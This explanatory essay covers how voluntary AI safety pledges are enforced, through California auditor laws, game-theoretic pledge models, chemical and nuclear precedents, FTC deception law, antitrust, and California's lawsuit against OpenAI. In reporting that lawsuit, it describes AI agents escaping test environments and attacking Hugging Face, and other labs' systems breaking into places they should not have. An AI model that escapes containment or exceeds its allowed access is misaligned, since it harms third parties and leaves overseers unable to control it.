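According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, California's two new laws regulate AI auditors but don't make an audit a condition of doing business in the state. The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that companies now have to be audited. From 2029, only a registered auditor may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assess a company in which they have a financial interest, and they have to keep their reports for ten years.

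Companies do have one reason to volunteer, because an audit can help reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm. Anthropic suggested a similar idea in its 2024 letter, which was to use liability and private regulators to reward effective safety work. A voluntary audit is much weaker than the yearly audit in SB 1047, and weaker even than the one Wiener cut from SB 53. OpenAI's change of position is therefore only modest evidence that the industry had accepted binding rules. The legislature was willing to require audits elsewhere. A day later, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent audits of child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

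On 18 September, within days of Dario Amodei's call for binding rules, Newsom signed an order that brought forward parts of the auditing laws by about a year. In it, he also asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing AI laws, and raised the possibility of placing verifiers permanently inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with the experts' advice.

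## Why pledges hold or give way

Verifiers stationed inside companies, one of the ideas Newsom asked experts to examine, would make it easier to catch a company that broke a promise. Whether that would deter a company from breaking one also depends on how much it would gain and what would happen to it afterwards.

### A pledge between two rivals

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company that promised outside testers thirty days with every new model, has one rival, Penrose, which has made the same promise. Breaking it gains Larkfield an amount g, mostly by letting it launch sooner. With probability p somebody finds out, and Larkfield then loses s in fines, customers and staff. If Larkfield cares only about its average profit, it keeps the promise when

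p × s ≥ g

Let g be 10 and s be 20, in millions of dollars. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company. If p is 0.3, the expected cost of breaking the promise is 0.3 × 20 = 6. That is less than 10, so Larkfield breaks it and comes out 4 ahead on average. If p is 0.6, the expected cost is 12, so Larkfield keeps the promise.

Penrose's behaviour changes g. While Penrose also waits thirty days, Larkfield loses little by waiting. If Penrose launches early, Larkfield loses customers every day it waits, so breaking its own promise might be worth 15 instead of 10.

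| Chance of detection | Expected cost | If Penrose keeps its promise (g = 10) | If Penrose breaks it (g = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | Larkfield breaks | Larkfield breaks |
| 0.6 | 12 | Larkfield keeps | Larkfield breaks |
| 0.8 | 16 | Larkfield keeps | Larkfield keeps |

In the middle row, the two companies can end up either both keeping the promise or both breaking it. Neither gains by breaking it while the other keeps it, but if one breaks it, the other does better to follow. Anthropic assumes something like this when it argues that careless competitors would set the pace. In a market where only the first company to launch makes much money, a company instead gains most by breaking the promise while its rival is still keeping it, so each has a reason to go first.

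The real companies most often changed the promise, an option the example so far leaves out. Suppose Larkfield can announce that it is dropping the thirty-day rule. It would certainly lose 4 to bad publicity but gain 10, ending up 6 ahead. Secretly breaking the promise when p is 0.6 would leave it 2 behind on average. Better detection alone therefore leads Larkfield to drop the rule openly, and it keeps its word only if doing that would also hurt it enough.

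This account fits much of the record. Anyone could see whether a company had published a safety framework by the Paris summit, and most of the Seoul signatories did so. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised, and outsiders could not see how much it received. But the account can't explain why Anthropic held back Mythos though its policy didn't require it to. Companies may also fear the harm itself, or the lawsuits and resignations that would follow.

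### A model in which companies choose whether to pledge

Larkfield had already made its promise, whereas *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies developers who can also decline to make one. The Future of Life Institute, which later campaigned for binding rules, helped fund the work.

In the model, two developers race to finish a long project. In each round, each developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra and moves the project forward at speed 1, while unsafe work moves it at a higher speed, v. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they tie. An unsafe developer also runs a risk, r, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

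In the main calculations the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs about 100 rounds to finish, and v is 1.5. The prize is therefore worth 100 a round to a safe winner and 150 to an unsafe one, which finishes sooner. If r is 0.5, a developer's average earnings per round are roughly as follows, leaving out some small running costs and income:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
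| Developer works safely | 50 | 0 |
| Developer works unsafely | 75 | 37.5 |

A developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both worked safely. This prisoner's dilemma arises only at some levels of risk. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > (1 − r) × v, that is, when r is above 1 − 1/v, or about 0.33. Even then, developers drift towards unsafe work until r passes 1 − 1/(3v), or about 0.78. Below 0.33, both developers earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues treat that as desirable innovation.

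The researchers then add pledges to their model. Before a race, the two developers can agree to work safely. If one breaks the agreement, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that punishes the other also loses a little speed itself. Nobody punishes a developer that never pledged. The researchers then calculate which strategies would prevail in the long run among 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns most.

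They compared the pledge system with a blanket rule that punishes all unsafe work. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, the blanket rule suppressed risk-taking even at low risk, where developers gained from it. The pledge system avoided this because developers could openly decline to pledge. At intermediate risk, where safety needs enforcing, pledges also produced more safe work than the blanket rule when punishment put a relatively heavy burden on the punisher.

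Pledges worked there because they were conditional. The successful developers worked safely only with a partner that had also pledged and took risks against anyone else, so a developer gained no advantage over them by refusing to pledge. When punishment was inefficient, some developers pledged and then cheated.

Several of the assumptions fit frontier AI well. Safety work takes time and money, being first is valuable, and nobody can measure the risk reliably in advance. Companies also make their promises conditional on what rivals do, as the exit clauses of 2024 and 2025 show.

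Other assumptions in the model fit frontier AI badly. Developers in the model always notice a broken pledge and can always slow the offender down, but if OpenAI skipped a test, Google would have no lawful way to slow OpenAI's research. Developers in the model also can't rewrite their pledges halfway through the race, though real companies can. The model has 100 developers imitating one another, while only a handful of companies compete at the frontier. Han and colleagues say that races with more than two developers lead to the same broad conclusions.

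The most important difference is that only the risk-taker loses in the model's disasters, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a biological weapon would kill people who had no part in the race. If r is 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 60 each per round, compared with 50 each if they work safely, so together they gain 20. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than 100 in the same units, the expected harm to them would be more than 0.2 × 100 = 20, which outweighs the developers' gain. The finding that blanket rules go too far at low risk therefore depends on leaving out harm to outsiders.

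The model also doesn't support pledges like those of 2023, even though the paper's title includes the word "voluntary". In the model, making a pledge is voluntary, but breaking it is always penalized. SB 53 is closer to this than the White House pledges are, because a company can be fined under it for violating the framework it wrote, although large developers can't opt out.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

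Other industries have tried pledges without penalties for much longer. The best-known test concerns Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1988. The industry wanted to win back public trust after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt the programme's codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning. At first nobody from outside checked whether they followed the codes, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

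*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care did not clean up faster than other companies, and found some evidence that they improved more slowly. The study used pollution reports that American factories must file with the government, covering about 3,600 plants at some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It adjusted for how toxic the chemicals were and for each plant's size and line of business. Members had also tended to be dirtier than comparable companies, which suggests that some joined to protect their reputations.

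Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not see. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants that belonged to 1,759 companies. They found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The association later made independent certification a condition of membership.

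American nuclear power companies had more success. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Its inspectors visit every plant about every two years and grade it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute announces the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where a bad grade is humiliating. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell sharply in the institute's first decade.

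The institute could also call on a regulator that had the power to close plants. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been found asleep in the control room. The institute, which had criticised the plant's managers for years, then wrote bluntly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The commission was tightening its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute.

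In the terms of the earlier example, the nuclear institute made p high through inspections, while the regulator made s high. But g was also low, because most electricity companies then had regional monopolies and could not take a rival's customers by skimping on safety, as AI companies can. The two industries do share one incentive, since an accident at one company brings regulation and public anger on the whole industry. The break-ins of summer 2026 had that effect, and within weeks the heads of several AI companies were asking for rules.

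The White House accord of 2026 has some features of the nuclear scheme, since an outside auditor reports to each company's board. But the companies don't see each other's results, and no regulator can close a laboratory that fails.

### How a public promise becomes a legal risk

Breaking a voluntary promise can carry a penalty even if no AI law mentions it, because American law forbids businesses to mislead the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to lie. Lecher (2026) explains in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that California's Unfair Competition Law similarly covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent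 practices.

These laws reach some promises more easily than others:

- "We monitor every test" describes what a company does now, so it is deceptive if the company doesn't do it.
- "We will pause if our safeguards are not ready" is about the future. It is deceptive if the company never intended to pause, but a company that honestly changes its mind and announces the change is much harder to sue.
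- "We believe companies should have robust controls" is an opinion, and probably too vague to mislead anyone.

The FTC built up this kind of enforcement through privacy policies, which were also promises that companies wrote for themselves. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled under an order that took effect in 2012. That first case brought no fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. The commission later accused Facebook of violating the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. A company can therefore expect a small penalty at first and a very large one if it persists.

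The FTC has already investigated OpenAI. In July 2023, eight days before the White House announced its pledges, The Washington Post reported that the FTC had demanded records on OpenAI's data security and on ChatGPT's false statements about real people. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent company, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Those orders were part of a study, which the FTC can conduct without accusing anyone. Both inquiries concerned harm to consumers, not the frontier safety pledges.

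The Cato Institute thinks the FTC could enforce the 2026 accord in the same way, but notes that the text doesn't say who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit would protect the company from a lawsuit. A new developer that never signed would have made no promise to enforce. If someone sued, courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's normal standard of care and apply it to companies that didn't sign.

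### California's case against OpenAI

The first big test of these ideas on frontier AI was a state lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit corporation over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims.

The first is unfair competition, which depends partly on OpenAI's public statements. According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but had failed to follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

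The second claim is public nuisance, a condition that endangers a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, government bodies and people online more than it benefits society. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a company that had never said anything about safety could face it too.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the conduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

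The fines could be trivial for OpenAI or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, at $2,500 per violation. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The order to change its testing, or to give up profits, could cost OpenAI more than the fines.

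The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, and neither it nor the opening pages mention SB 53. The state could still invoke SB 53, because a practice counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But Bonta had good reason to start with older laws. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face attack may not be one, and a claim about misleading statements does not require such an incident.

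OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

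Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also broke into places they should not have. That may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, if it can show that it was about as careful as anyone knew how to be. It helps little against the deception claim, which is about whether OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring were true. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The case also shows how much detection depends on the company. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI and, according to NPR, is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that its subpoenas had produced little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. If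 the state wins on this point, other companies will find it riskier to withhold records, which would make detection more likely in later cases.

### Better-kept promises, or fewer of them

Suits like this make it riskier for a company to say one thing and do another. The company can avoid that risk by doing what it said or by saying less, and its lawyers will probably suggest saying less because it is cheaper.

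Another California case gives companies a reason to be careful with warnings as well as promises. A few days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own statements against them, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade report that cites MediaPost, says the groups want further AI development suspended.

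As private parties, the groups must show that they lost money or property, which the state does not have to do. But if a case like theirs succeeded, a frank risk report could become a liability, and the public would lose some of its best information about these models.

Vaguer promises had appeared before either suit was filed. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with public goals in February 2026, and the White House accord used the words "believe" and "should" in September. So the suits can't have caused those changes, although lawyers may have had the older privacy cases in mind.

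Some evidence suggests that companies will keep making promises despite California's suit. Within three weeks of it, OpenAI and the accord's other signatories accepted their December and January deadlines, and Anthropic announced its 14-day rule. Both promises are specific enough to sue over. But the White House was pressing for the deadlines, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so these weeks may not be typical.

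The history of privacy policies suggests what might happen in the longer run. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a policy, so companies could not avoid deception suits by staying silent. Many instead wrote long policies that allowed them to do almost anything. Similarly, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them write it loosely. Deception law works best when another law specifies what companies must promise.

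Claims that don't depend on a company's words avoid this problem. If California wins on public nuisance, an AI company will gain nothing by promising less, because it will be liable for dangerous testing whatever it promised. Some of the other suits against OpenAI also combine claims about the company's words with claims about its conduct. Florida sued in June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other things, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, report that eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks. Those eight cases concern chatbots people already use, and won't settle what a company owes the public when it tests an unreleased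 model.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Larkfield and Penrose could avoid their worst outcome by agreeing to both wait thirty days, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and delaying a product customers want can be a restraint.

On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei called for slower development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

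The case would look weak if the public statements were the only evidence. Courts generally want proof that competitors agreed, and rivals who say similar things may simply share an opinion. American law also protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, which is much of what Amodei was doing. But competitors can reach an agreement in public. A plaintiff could present Amodei's essay as an offer, and Altman's statement of support and Musk's "Dario is right" as acceptances. That argument would be stronger if the companies then slowed down together.

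Good intentions would not be a complete antitrust defence for AI companies that agreed to delay their models. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that a defendant can't justify restraining it by arguing that competition is dangerous. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they defended their agreement on safety grounds.

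Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can usually share security flaws and testing methods without much legal risk, and the Frontier Model Forum exists partly for that purpose. A slowdown would require companies to decide jointly how fast to train models or when to release them, which carries far more legal risk.

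Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents business and has opposed AI safety laws, so its choice of question and experts deserves some caution. The experts' concern nevertheless has a good precedent. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing the equipment. They had presented the programme as cooperation for the public good. An AI exemption written too broadly could likewise let companies agree to put off expensive safeguards.

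A company can already describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would reassure companies that want to coordinate a delay, but it would not stop customers from suing them.
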